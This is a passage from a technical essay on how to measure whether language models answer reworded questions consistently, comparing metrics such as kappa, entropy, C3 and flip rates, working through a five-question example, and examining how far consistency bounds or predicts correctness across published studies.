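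The remedy is to relabel the letters at random for each question, applying the same relabelling to all the answers to that question. Agreement within a question stays the same, while the letter frequencies in the pool even out. Cho and Watson compile their statistics from 1,000 random permutations of the results with the labels remapped. In the example, perfectly even frequencies would lower *P*ₑ to 0.25 and raise kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 without any change in the model's answers. Five questions are too few to even out the letters completely, but a benchmark with thousands of questions would come close.

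Yes/no questions are an exception because "yes" means the same thing in every question. Leaving those labels unshuffled tests whether the model's answers are more consistent than its overall tendency to answer "yes" would explain. This can be useful, but it is a different quantity from the shuffled kappa, so a paper should say which it reports.

Kappa measures agreement after a deduction for chance, so it isn't the percentage of matching answers. Cho and Watson describe a kappa of 75.0 on reading questions from SQuADv2 as 75% agreement among the rewordings, but the actual share of matching pairs must have been higher.

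### Same split, different score

Normalisation makes a score depend on the format of the question as well as on the answers. Here is the same 4-to-2 split of six answers on questions with different numbers of options:

| Options | Pairwise agreement | Certainty | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

If six answers to a yes/no question split 4 to 2, that is about what coin-tossing would produce, but six random picks from ten options would rarely land on only two of them. The normalised scores measure how far the answers are from an even spread across the options. Pairwise agreement measures how likely two users with different wordings are to get the same answer, and the number of options makes no difference to those users.

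An evaluator can also divide the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, log 6 here, which gives the 4-to-2 split a certainty of 0.64 whatever the format. This works for free text, which has no list of options, and a score of 0 means that all six answers differ. On yes/no questions, however, the score can't reach 0 because six answers can't all differ, and even a 3-to-3 split scores 0.61. If the divisor is log *k* instead, the score can't reach 0 when there are more options than answers. With ten options, six different answers still score 0.22.

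No single score therefore means "no better than guessing" for all the metrics. The table gives the expected scores of a model that picks an option at random for each of six wordings:

| Metric | Five-question example | Guesser, four options | Guesser, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rate | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Plurality share | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
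| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Certainty | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| M2 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.34 | about 0 | about 0 |

A plurality share of 0.66 on yes/no questions is no better than random guessing. Certainty and M2 are meant to start from 0, but a random guesser scores above 0 on both because six random answers seldom spread evenly. Of the seven metrics, only kappa gives the guesser a score of about 0 in both formats, given enough questions.

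Which dataset gives the more consistent results can depend on the formula. Cho and Watson measured gpt-3.5-turbo on BoolQ, where every question has two options, and on MathQA, where questions have more. On the validation sets, certainty was 51.5 for BoolQ and 64.4 for MathQA, so the model appears more consistent on MathQA. But for the same answers, M2 was higher on BoolQ (54.7 against 47.8), and so was kappa (43.3 against 29.8).

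The formula is incomplete for free text because Cho and Watson define *k* as the number of possible choices, which an open question doesn't have. When they asked SQuADv2 questions without the accompanying passage, certainty was 74.7 on the training set and 90.4 on the validation set. M2 also rose, from 76.4 to 86.3, while kappa changed little, from 66.3 to 64.6. A larger *k* in the validation run would produce this pattern, because certainty and M2 both rise with *k* when the answers stay the same. This explanation is a guess, but a 16-point difference in certainty between two parts of one dataset is hard to attribute to the model.

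Scores from different formats are therefore comparable only if the metric ignores the format, and even then readers have to consider the score a guesser would get.

### When the answers are free text

All the metrics so far require an evaluator to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, where Nalbandyan and colleagues extract the chosen letter from each response and compare the letters. For maths problems, they use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equivalent, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

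Free text needs a rule for what counts as the same answer. Suppose a model answers six wordings of "Where is the Mona Lisa housed?" with "The Louvre", "the Louvre", "Louvre Museum", "In the Louvre in Paris", "Paris" and "The Louvre". Here is how four rules would group the answers:

| Rule | Group sizes | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.07 |
| Identical after dropping capitals and "the" | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
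| Same meaning, strictly | 5, 1 | 0.67 |
| Same meaning, leniently | 6 | 1.00 |

String matching gives the same result every time, but it is suitable only for short answers in a fixed form, such as names, dates and numbers.

One way to group answers by meaning is to use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and a clustering program then groups the answers whose lists are close together. Cho and Watson group their answers this way, then use a second model to rank the answers in each cluster by how well they fit the original question. The evaluator has to choose how similar two answers must be to count as the same, and this threshold is hard to set. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 50 paraphrases of each of 30 sentences and measured the cosine similarity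 of every pair within a group, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. About 5% of the pairs fell below 0.81, so a program with its threshold there would treat those paraphrases as different.

*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers by entailment instead of closeness. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. "In the Louvre in Paris" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail "in the Louvre", since Paris has other museums, so the two answers go in separate groups. A language model trained to recognise entailment makes these judgements. The entropy formula is then applied to the groups instead of the strings, so ten ways of saying the same thing count as one answer.

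An evaluator can also ask a language model whether two answers are the same. Zhao and colleagues chose this method over embeddings, which they consider too limited. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 490 questions and had GPT-4, itself one of the models under test, judge every pair of responses. They told it to require an exact match for tasks with fixed answers and to accept a similar meaning for open-ended writing. The judge can reply only "same" or "contradicted", so neither label fits answers such as "Paris" and "the Louvre", which differ without contradicting each other. Wu and colleagues ask a model whether two answers are "essentially the same" and have it reply with 1 or 0.

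Ten responses to a question form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair across 490 questions takes about 22,000 judgements for each model tested. Wu and colleagues report tens of millions of comparisons for their experiments, which they made with Qwen3-8B, a small open model they ran on their own hardware.

Pairwise agreement can use such judgements directly. Unanimity, the plurality share, entropy and M2 need the answers sorted into groups, and pairwise judgements don't always produce clear groups. A judge may match "in the Louvre in Paris" with both "Paris" and "the Louvre", but not match "Paris" with "the Louvre". The evaluator then has to decide whether these answers make one group or two, and the score depends on the decision. A mistaken or missed match also changes the consistency score without any change in the model.

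### Comparing whole distributions

If an evaluator draws many answers to each wording, each wording has its own distribution of answers, and the comparison can be between distributions.

*Cross-contextual consistency*, or C3, the metric that Wu and colleagues propose, works like this. It doesn't involve rewording the question. A language model writes a short sentence on the same topic that neither supports nor contradicts the answer, and the evaluator puts it in front of the unchanged question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, the prompt remarks that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Wu and colleagues avoid paraphrases because a model that rewrites a question may shift its meaning. They draw 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to versions with added sentences, all at a temperature of 1. The score is

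C3 = 1 − *D*(*P*, *P*′)

where *P* is the distribution of answers to the plain question, *P*′ is the distribution averaged over the versions with an added sentence, and *D* is a distance scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The main choice for *D* is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a standard way to test whether two samples come from the same source. It uses a function that measures the similarity of any two answers. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the samples come from the same source, answers are as similar across samples as within them, so the result is about zero.

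In the simplest case, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they aren't. The formula then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the shares:

MMD² = Σ (*p*ₐ − *p*′ₐ)²

Suppose the model answers the plain question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the added sentences make it 50% each. The squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so the distance is 0.42. The largest possible value with this similarity function is √2, or 1.41, and dividing by it gives 0.30, for a C3 of 0.70. (The similarity functions that Wu and colleagues use vary with the type of task.)

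C3 largely removes sampling noise because it measures the distance between two distributions, which responds mainly to what the added context changes. The only noise left comes from chance differences between the two samples of 30.

But a high C3 doesn't require the model to give the same answer twice. If a model guesses evenly among four options, with or without the extra sentence, its two answer distributions are identical. Their distance is zero, so C3 is 1, while pairwise agreement is 0.25. By the definition of consistency used here, this model is about as inconsistent as it can be, so C3 is better understood as measuring insensitivity to context.

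Averaging over the added sentences can also hide effects. Suppose the model is split evenly between A and B on the plain question, half of the sentences push it entirely to A, and the other half push it entirely to B. The average is still an even split, so C3 would again be 1, although every sentence changed the model's behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also test a simpler version that pairs one answer from each sample and computes the share of pairs that match. The guesser scores 0.25 on this version. With one answer to the original and one to each variant, the score equals 1 minus the flip rate, or 0.60 in the five-question example, so this version extends the flip rate to repeated sampling. On SimpleQA, the two versions separated right from wrong answers about equally well.

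Computing C3 requires no answer key, but Wu and colleagues needed one to check whether the added sentences were neutral. For 26 models on a set of statistics questions, they counted how many of 30 answers were correct with and without the sentences, and the differences centred near zero. This shows that the sentences, taken together, didn't push the models towards or away from the correct answers, but they acknowledge that it doesn't prove each sentence neutral.

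### Three kinds of flip

A flip can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a wrong answer into a right one, or one wrong answer into another. The last kind can't occur on yes/no questions. The five-question example has ten flips among 25 variants. Two go from right to wrong, both on Q2. Five go from wrong to right, four on Q3 and one on Q5. The other three go from one wrong answer to another, all on Q5, where the model moves from C to B twice and to D once.

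Only the first two kinds affect accuracy. The change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right flips minus the right-to-wrong flips, divided by the number of variants. In the example, this is (5 − 2)/25, or 0.12, which matches the rise from 0.40 on the originals to 0.52 on the variants. The flip rate counts all three kinds. Someone without the answer key sees ten changed letters but can't tell which changes turned a wrong answer into a right one.

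In a small public-health study, two models had equal flip rates but different losses. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested four small models at temperature 0 on 100 questions from each of three datasets. PubMedQA has biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. MedQA has four-option clinical questions, and the third dataset asks whether a tweet is for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. In one condition, they placed a false health claim before the question, with a notice that the evidence doesn't support it. Because this adds context rather than rewording the question, the results reflect susceptibility to misinformation more than sensitivity to phrasing, but flips are counted the same way.

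Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed their answer on about 19.5% of the questions. Qwen's accuracy fell 6 points, from 60% to 54%, and GPT-4.1-Nano's fell 8, from 66% to 58%. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more of its correct answers, while Qwen more often moved from one wrong answer to another.

That may be true, but the published totals don't establish it. A rate of 19.5% on 300 questions is about 58 flips. Qwen had a net loss of 18 correct answers and GPT-4.1-Nano a net loss of 24, and many combinations of flips would produce these figures. The table shows the two extremes for each model, taking into account the accuracy on each dataset:

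| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fewest losses | 20 | 2 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most losses | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano, fewest losses | 24 | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano, most losses | 41 | 17 | 0 |

If Qwen also corrected 20 of its mistakes, it could have lost 38 correct answers while GPT-4.1-Nano lost only 24, the opposite of the paper's explanation. The two models' net losses also differ by only six questions out of 300, too few to rank them with any confidence.

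The study's other condition replaced medical terms with everyday ones, and GPT-4.1-Nano's accuracy was 66% before and after. But it lost two points on PubMedQA and gained one on each of the other datasets, so at least four answers changed between right and wrong and cancelled out in the total. Zhao and Yang had the answer key for every question, so they could have counted the changes in each direction, which would have shown how the two models differ.

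## What disagreement and agreement prove about correctness

On Q2 of the five-question example, the model answers A to four wordings and B to two. Even without the answer key, a reader can tell that at least two of the six answers are wrong. If A is right, the two Bs are wrong. If B is right, the four As are wrong, and if the answer is C or D, all six are. On Q1 and Q4, all six answers match, so they could all be right or all be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for two experts who take one test. Experts who disagree on any question can't both have a perfect score, but agreement on every question doesn't rule out any score.

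The argument from disagreement depends on three premises: the variants mean the same thing, the question has at most one right answer, and the evaluator compares the answers correctly. The argument also holds when a question has no right answer, because then every answer is wrong. When a premise fails, a disagreement may reveal a fault in the test rather than in the model.

### Variants that change the question

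Because rewriting can shift a question's meaning, Wu and colleagues avoid paraphrases, while Faghih and colleagues filter theirs. GPT-4.1-mini writes each paraphrase, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a formal tone". A program then removes near-copies by discarding any paraphrase whose shared words with the original make up 80% or more of the shorter question. The other two filters check that the meaning is the same. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether both questions ask for exactly the same information, and a small model trained to recognise entailment must find that each question entails the other.

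Both checks have weaknesses. One has GPT-4.1-mini evaluate its own output, and the other uses entailment, which is a relation between statements and so applies only loosely to questions. Faghih and colleagues therefore had five people judge about 1,250 pairs. Their judgements agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs for TruthfulQA, 96.9% for SimpleQA, 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K.

These rates are per pair, but one bad paraphrase in a set is enough to cause a disagreement. The GSM8K questions averaged 8.4 paraphrases each. If each paraphrase independently had a 7.6% chance of being bad, about half of the sets would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because bad paraphrases tend to cluster on questions that are hard to reword, and not every shift in meaning changes the answer. But GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades on only 15% of the GSM8K sets, so bad paraphrases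 could explain a large share of those conflicts.

A stricter filter gives some idea of how large that part is. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase, human agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often the grade of the original answer differed from the most common grade over all wordings:

| Model | Original filter | With GPT-5 as second judge |
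|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 11.4% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the strictness of the filter, which is fair for the overall pattern and for the weaker models. For the three strongest models in the table, however, between a quarter and a half of the apparent instability disappeared under the stricter filter. The counts are small (for GPT-4.1, roughly 30 questions before and 20 after), but a drop makes sense because a strong model makes few errors of its own, so faults in the test cause a larger share of its disagreements. An evaluator should read the variants before treating such a disagreement as an error.

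### Questions with more than one right answer

Disagreement between a model's answers proves an error only if the answers exclude one another. A model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 may answer 11 the first time and 13 the next, and both are correct. "Paris" and "the Louvre" are likewise compatible answers to the question of where the Mona Lisa is. Most multiple-choice questions are designed so that their options exclude one another, but answers to an open question do so only if its author worded it carefully.

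Questions of judgement may have no single right answer. In the MT-Bench dataset, human experts judging which of two chatbot responses is better agree with each other about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that his logic assumes an answer key exists and can't test that assumption. If a model's preference between two responses changes with the wording, the responses may be about equally good, so the change doesn't show that either verdict is false.

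"I don't know" doesn't contradict "Tolstoy", so a model that gives both is unreliable but hasn't necessarily said anything false. An evaluator who wants proof of false statements should therefore set non-answers aside before comparing the rest. This matters for a model that declines as often as GPT-4o did on SimpleQA.

### Differences that come from the matching

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from the scoring. It tests seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Rigid answer matching rejects a correct answer that uses a synonym. Log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to given answers instead of checking what it writes, can also miss correct responses. When a language model judged the answers instead, scores varied much less between prompts. The study is about accuracy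 scores, but the same problem affects consistency metrics, since a program that fails to match a synonym with the answer key will also fail to match two synonymous answers.

A model judge is also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares five paraphrases of the judge's instructions and finds none that is consistently best. The default prompt ranked first in only 5–24% of resamples of the data, compared with the 20% expected from picking one of the five prompts at random. A judge can also be too lenient and miss a real contradiction, so the smaller variation under model judges isn't all due to better matching.

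Small matching errors add up quickly when a judge compares every pair of answers. Six equivalent answers to a question form 15 pairs. If the judge misses 2% of true matches, independently each time, it will report at least one false disagreement on about 26% of such questions.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this trouble, but models still answer them inconsistently. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), the average model chose the same option for every paraphrase on about 70–85% of questions. On the other 15–30%, it chose two, three or four different options. If the paraphrases preserved the meaning of the questions, at least one of its answers to each of these questions was wrong, and answer matching can't account for the error.

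### Repeating the same prompt

When a model gives two contradictory answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, whether the prompts were identical or worded differently. This holds even if sampling noise caused the difference, but such noise weakens the claim that the wording caused the error.

The control is to ask each wording several times. Let *D*within be the chance that two answers to the same wording differ, averaged over the wordings, and let *D*between be the chance that two answers to different wordings differ. The wording accounts for the excess:

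excess = *D*between − *D*within

Suppose a model answers one wording with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Two answers to that wording differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a second wording produces the same split, answers to different wordings also differ 32% of the time, so the excess disagreement is zero.

If the second wording instead splits the answers evenly, two answers to it differ half the time. *D*within is then 0.41, the average of 0.32 and 0.50, and *D*between is 0.50. The excess is 0.09, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without any rewording. For two wordings, the excess is always half the sum of the squared differences between the answer shares. This is half the squared MMD from the previous section, which was 0.18 for the same two distributions.

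At temperature 0, *D*within should be zero, so any disagreement between sound variants comes from the wording. However, the disagreement doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose one wording gives A a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, with the remaining probability on B. At temperature 0, the answer flips from A to B. With random sampling at temperature 1, the excess is 0.0004, far too small to notice. Flips at temperature 0 therefore include many cases in which the model was nearly undecided under every wording.

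### How many errors the answers prove

When the premises hold, the answers prove a minimum number of errors. The key can match only one of the answers given to a question, and at best it matches the most common one. The share of correct answers to a question therefore can't exceed its plurality share, and the same is true of the averages:

average accuracy ≤ mean plurality share

In the example, this is 0.50 ≤ 0.73. Put another way, at least eight of the 30 answers must be wrong:

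| Question | Answers | Wrong at least | Actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 6 A | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 4 A, 2 B | 2 | 2 |
| Q3 | 4 A, 2 B | 2 | 2 |
| Q4 | 6 B | 0 | 6 |
| Q5 | 2 B, 2 C, 1 A, 1 D | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 8 | 15 |

The count is exact on Q1, Q2 and Q3, where the plurality answer is correct. Six of the seven errors it misses are on Q4.

Pairwise disagreement gives another minimum. Two answers can differ only if at least one of them is wrong, and the chance of that is at most twice the error rate. Turned round:

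mean error ≥ ½ × pairwise disagreement

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, note the same limits for two neural networks with equal error rates. The networks' disagreement can range from zero, if they make identical errors, to twice the error rate, if they never err on the same item. In the example, pairwise disagreement is 0.39, so the error rate must be at least 0.19.

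The plurality share shows that the error rate is at least 0.27, a stronger bound than pairwise agreement gives. It can never give a weaker one, because the pairwise bound holds for every possible answer key, including one made up of the plurality answers, and with that key the error rate is exactly 1 minus the plurality share. The pairwise bound is still useful when only pairwise figures are available. The pairwise agreement that Nalbandyan and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro implies that at least about 8% of Llama-3.1 405B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1 8B's were wrong, assuming that each question has only one right option.

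For worst-case accuracy, there is an exact equation. A model can answer every wording correctly only if it gives the same answer to all of them, so

worst-case accuracy = unanimity rate − share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer

Worst-case accuracy can't exceed the unanimity rate, and the difference between them is the rate of consistent errors. In the example, the unanimity rate is 0.40 and worst-case accuracy is 0.20, so the rate of consistent errors is 0.20. Dividing worst-case accuracy by the unanimity rate gives the chance that a unanimous answer is correct, which is 50% here. Without the answer key, we can only compute the unanimity rate.

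Disagreement can also prove that the model answered correctly at least once. If a yes/no question has a correct answer and the model says "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, one of those answers must be correct. On Q5, the model gives all four options across the wordings, so it must be right at least once, whichever option is correct. On Q2, it gives only two of the four, so both could be wrong.

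These limits let an evaluator reject a model without labelling anything. If a task requires an average accuracy of 75%, the model in the example fails because its average accuracy can be at most 73%. Corrada-Emmanuel builds "no-knowledge alarms" on this principle for language models that grade the work of other models. He compares them to smoke alarms, which don't show what is burning or how to put it out. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because a model that gets every question wrong would never trigger one if it gave the same answer to every wording of each question.

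### The same answers under another key

The 30 answers in the example are compatible with any key. With five questions and four options, there are 1,024 possible keys, and trying them all shows how much the answers leave open:

| Accuracy | Lowest over all keys | With the actual key | Highest over all keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Worst-case | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
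| Best-case | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the answer key for Q1 to Q5 were C, C, C, C and D, only one of the model's 30 answers would be correct, its single D on Q5. If the key were A, A, A, B and B, 22 would be correct. The unanimity rate, pairwise agreement, entropy and every other unsupervised metric are the same under both keys.

Disagreement among the model's answers lowers its highest possible accuracy and, on Q5, slightly raises the lowest. Agreement doesn't narrow the range at all, so if the model had given six identical answers to every question, its average accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1. When consistency rises, the highest possible accuracy rises too, but the actual accuracy may rise, fall or stay the same.

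In practice, nobody considers all 1,024 keys equally likely. An evaluator who sees a good model give the same answer six times will usually believe it, often with reason, but that belief depends on an assumption about how the model's errors arise. Statisticians have proposed several such assumptions, two of which lead to simple formulas.

### If errors were independent

Suppose a model answers every wording of every question correctly with the same probability *a*, independently each time. When it is wrong, it picks evenly among the *k* − 1 wrong options. Two answers match if both are right, which has probability *a*², or if both are the same wrong option, so

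agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²/(*k* − 1)

An evaluator could measure the agreement and solve for *a*, but on yes/no questions there are two solutions. An accuracy of 0.7 gives an agreement of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and an accuracy of 0.3 gives 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Models with these two accuracies therefore look equally consistent. But if a model gives the same answer six times, the probability that the answer is right is 99.4% at an accuracy of 0.7 and 0.6% at an accuracy of 0.3.

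To choose between the solutions, the evaluator has to know that the model does better than a coin toss on these questions, which is already a claim about correctness. That claim may be safe for ordinary trivia, but it is much less safe for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

More options can remove the ambiguity, depending on how the errors are distributed. With four options and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, an agreement of 0.58 corresponds only to an accuracy of 0.75. If every error falls on the same wrong option, the question effectively has two options, and accuracies of 0.7 and 0.3 again produce the same agreement.

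Independence is the weaker assumption. Under it, the agreement of 0.61 in the five-question example would imply an accuracy of 0.77. The true accuracy is 0.50, and the same answers limit accuracy to at most 0.73. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes that errors are scattered over the test, whereas the six errors on Q4 occur together.

As in the example, real models' errors are not independent. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, ran nine models on 100 items from each of six datasets, with 24 configurations per item. The configurations included paraphrases, changed example answers in the prompt, random added text and different temperatures. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews by sentiment, the models were 95–97% accurate. If errors at those rates were independent, only 33–54% of the reviews would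 get the same answer in all 24 configurations, but the measured share was 81–94%. An evaluator who assumed independence would infer from the measured shares an error rate below 1%, when the true rate was 3–5%.

Differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make the formula overestimate accuracy. Suppose a model is always right on half of a set of yes/no questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 0.70. Agreement is 1 on the easy half and 0.52 on the hard half, or 0.76 overall, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 0.86.

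Difficulty has the same effect on people. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts judged a series of comparisons. Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less often than independent errors would predict. This count alone doesn't establish that the experts share a way of judging, because simulated experts who had nothing in common except the difficulty of the comparisons reached the same count in 4–9% of runs. The study therefore tests the size of the gap between observed and predicted disagreement instead of relying on the count.

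Asking one model the same question more times doesn't help. When a system samples answers at random to the same prompt, the draws are independent for that question, but the probability of a correct answer still differs from one question to the next, so the formula fails. Further samples give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers B, but no information about whether B is right. Wu and colleagues list repeatedly producing the same incorrect answer as a known failure of repeated sampling. Rewording the prompt doesn't change the model, so an error learned in training can persist there too.

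Corrada-Emmanuel traces methods for grading experts without an answer key back at least to Dawid and Skene's 1979 work on doctors' error rates. These methods compare several people, who may have different blind spots. Six answers from one model are closer to one doctor's opinion asked for six times, so they may all share the same blind spots.

### If the model were calibrated

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be correct 80% of the time. If this holds for every possible answer, not just the most likely one, we can calculate the error rate from the disagreement.

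If a calibrated model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 to each of 100 yes/no questions, two randomly drawn answers to the same question differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Because the model is calibrated, "yes" is correct for 80 of the questions, on which the model is wrong 20% of the time, and "no" is correct for the other 20, on which it is wrong 80% of the time. Each group therefore contributes 16 expected errors, so the error rate is also 0.32. Both rates equal 2*q*(1 − *q*) for any probability *q* of answering "yes", so they are also equal over a whole test, even if *q* varies between questions.

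Jiang and colleagues proved this while trying to explain a surprising result in image recognition. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and compared their predictions on new images. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks that differed in both training data and starting values had an average error rate of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of images. Networks that saw the same data in a different order had an average error rate of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of images. Disagreement could have been anywhere between zero and about 67%, but it was close to the error rate.

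Jiang and colleagues remark that the proof also covers two random draws from a single network, provided that the network is calibrated. It could therefore apply, in principle, to one language model that answers the same question twice.

Checking calibration requires labels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular for that reason. They also tested whether an evaluator could check calibration once and then rely on it elsewhere. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, calibration got worse as the networks disagreed more, and worse again on a related dataset that included images from another source. They conclude that an evaluator with enough labels to verify calibration might as well use them to measure the error directly. They do confirm that error rose almost linearly with disagreement,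 though the calibration measures don't explain this pattern.

How well a language model's agreement with itself predicts correctness depends heavily on its training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even with fewer than a billion parameters.

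Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why a base model's consistency should match its accuracy. If the model gave its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of that answer would improve its text predictions. Training rewards such improvements, so the mismatch shouldn't last. This explanation requires that training reward accurate probabilities and that the model be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

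Most models in everyday use don't meet the first condition, because developers train them further to follow instructions and to earn high ratings. These models have often been miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. In one comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example responses but got clearly worse after training on preferences between responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines whether the chat format is partly responsible, since earlier studies had tested such models only in that format.

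Step-by-step reasoning violates the second condition, because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always correct but made up only a weak plurality of the samples, so disagreement would have overstated the error of a majority vote. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder maths problems, so an evaluator can't apply a fixed correction. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) calls it an open question whether calibration by meaning survives in multi-step reasoning, and presents a benchmark of long scientific answers to test it.

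Where Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration, it covers only the most common answer. Kirsch and Gal point out that this isn't enough to make disagreement equal error. Such calibration does imply that the mean plurality share equals plurality accuracy, which would still be useful. In the five-question example, the mean plurality share is 0.73 and plurality accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by this measure.

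Wu and colleagues measured how far consistency scores were from accuracy for 16 models. They used *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems, the average gap was 14 points for repeated sampling and 16 for paraphrasing. On SimpleQA, it was 39 and 41 points. Reading those scores as probabilities of being right would have been badly misleading on the harder questions.

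Calibration is also little help in interpreting a test that asks each wording once at temperature 0. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 60% under all six wordings of a question. At temperature 0, it answers A all six times, so the measured disagreement is zero, but A is wrong on 40% of such questions.

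## How well consistency predicts correctness in experiments

Researchers have tested whether a model's consistent answers are correct more often than its inconsistent ones, whether a model is more accurate on benchmarks where it is more consistent, and whether more consistent models are more accurate. A correlation in one of these comparisons doesn't imply a correlation in another, so a reported correlation means little unless we know what the researchers compared.

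### Which answers of one model are right

Wu and colleagues tested four scores for deciding which of a single model's answers to trust, using 16 models and six benchmarks. The scores are C3, which compares the answers with and without a neutral sentence before the question; agreement among repeated answers to one prompt; agreement among answers to paraphrases; and the model's self-reported confidence.

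The main measure is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In the five-question example, the score for each question's plurality answer is its plurality share. The correct answers, on Q1 to Q3, score 1.00, 0.67 and 0.67, and the wrong ones, on Q4 and Q5, score 1.00 and 0.33. Among the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer scores higher in the three pairs with Q5, Q1 ties with Q4, and Q2 and Q3 score lower than Q4. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 3.5/6, or 0.58. It would be 1 without the consistent error on Q4.

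AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Expected calibration error shows whether the scores can serve as probabilities. In the example, the two answers that score 1.00 are right half the time, a gap of 0.50 between score and accuracy. The two that score 0.67 are both right and the one that scores 0.33 is wrong, so each of those groups has a gap of 0.33. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 0.40.

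These are the AUROCs, averaged over the 16 models:

| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing | Self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple maths) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
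| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

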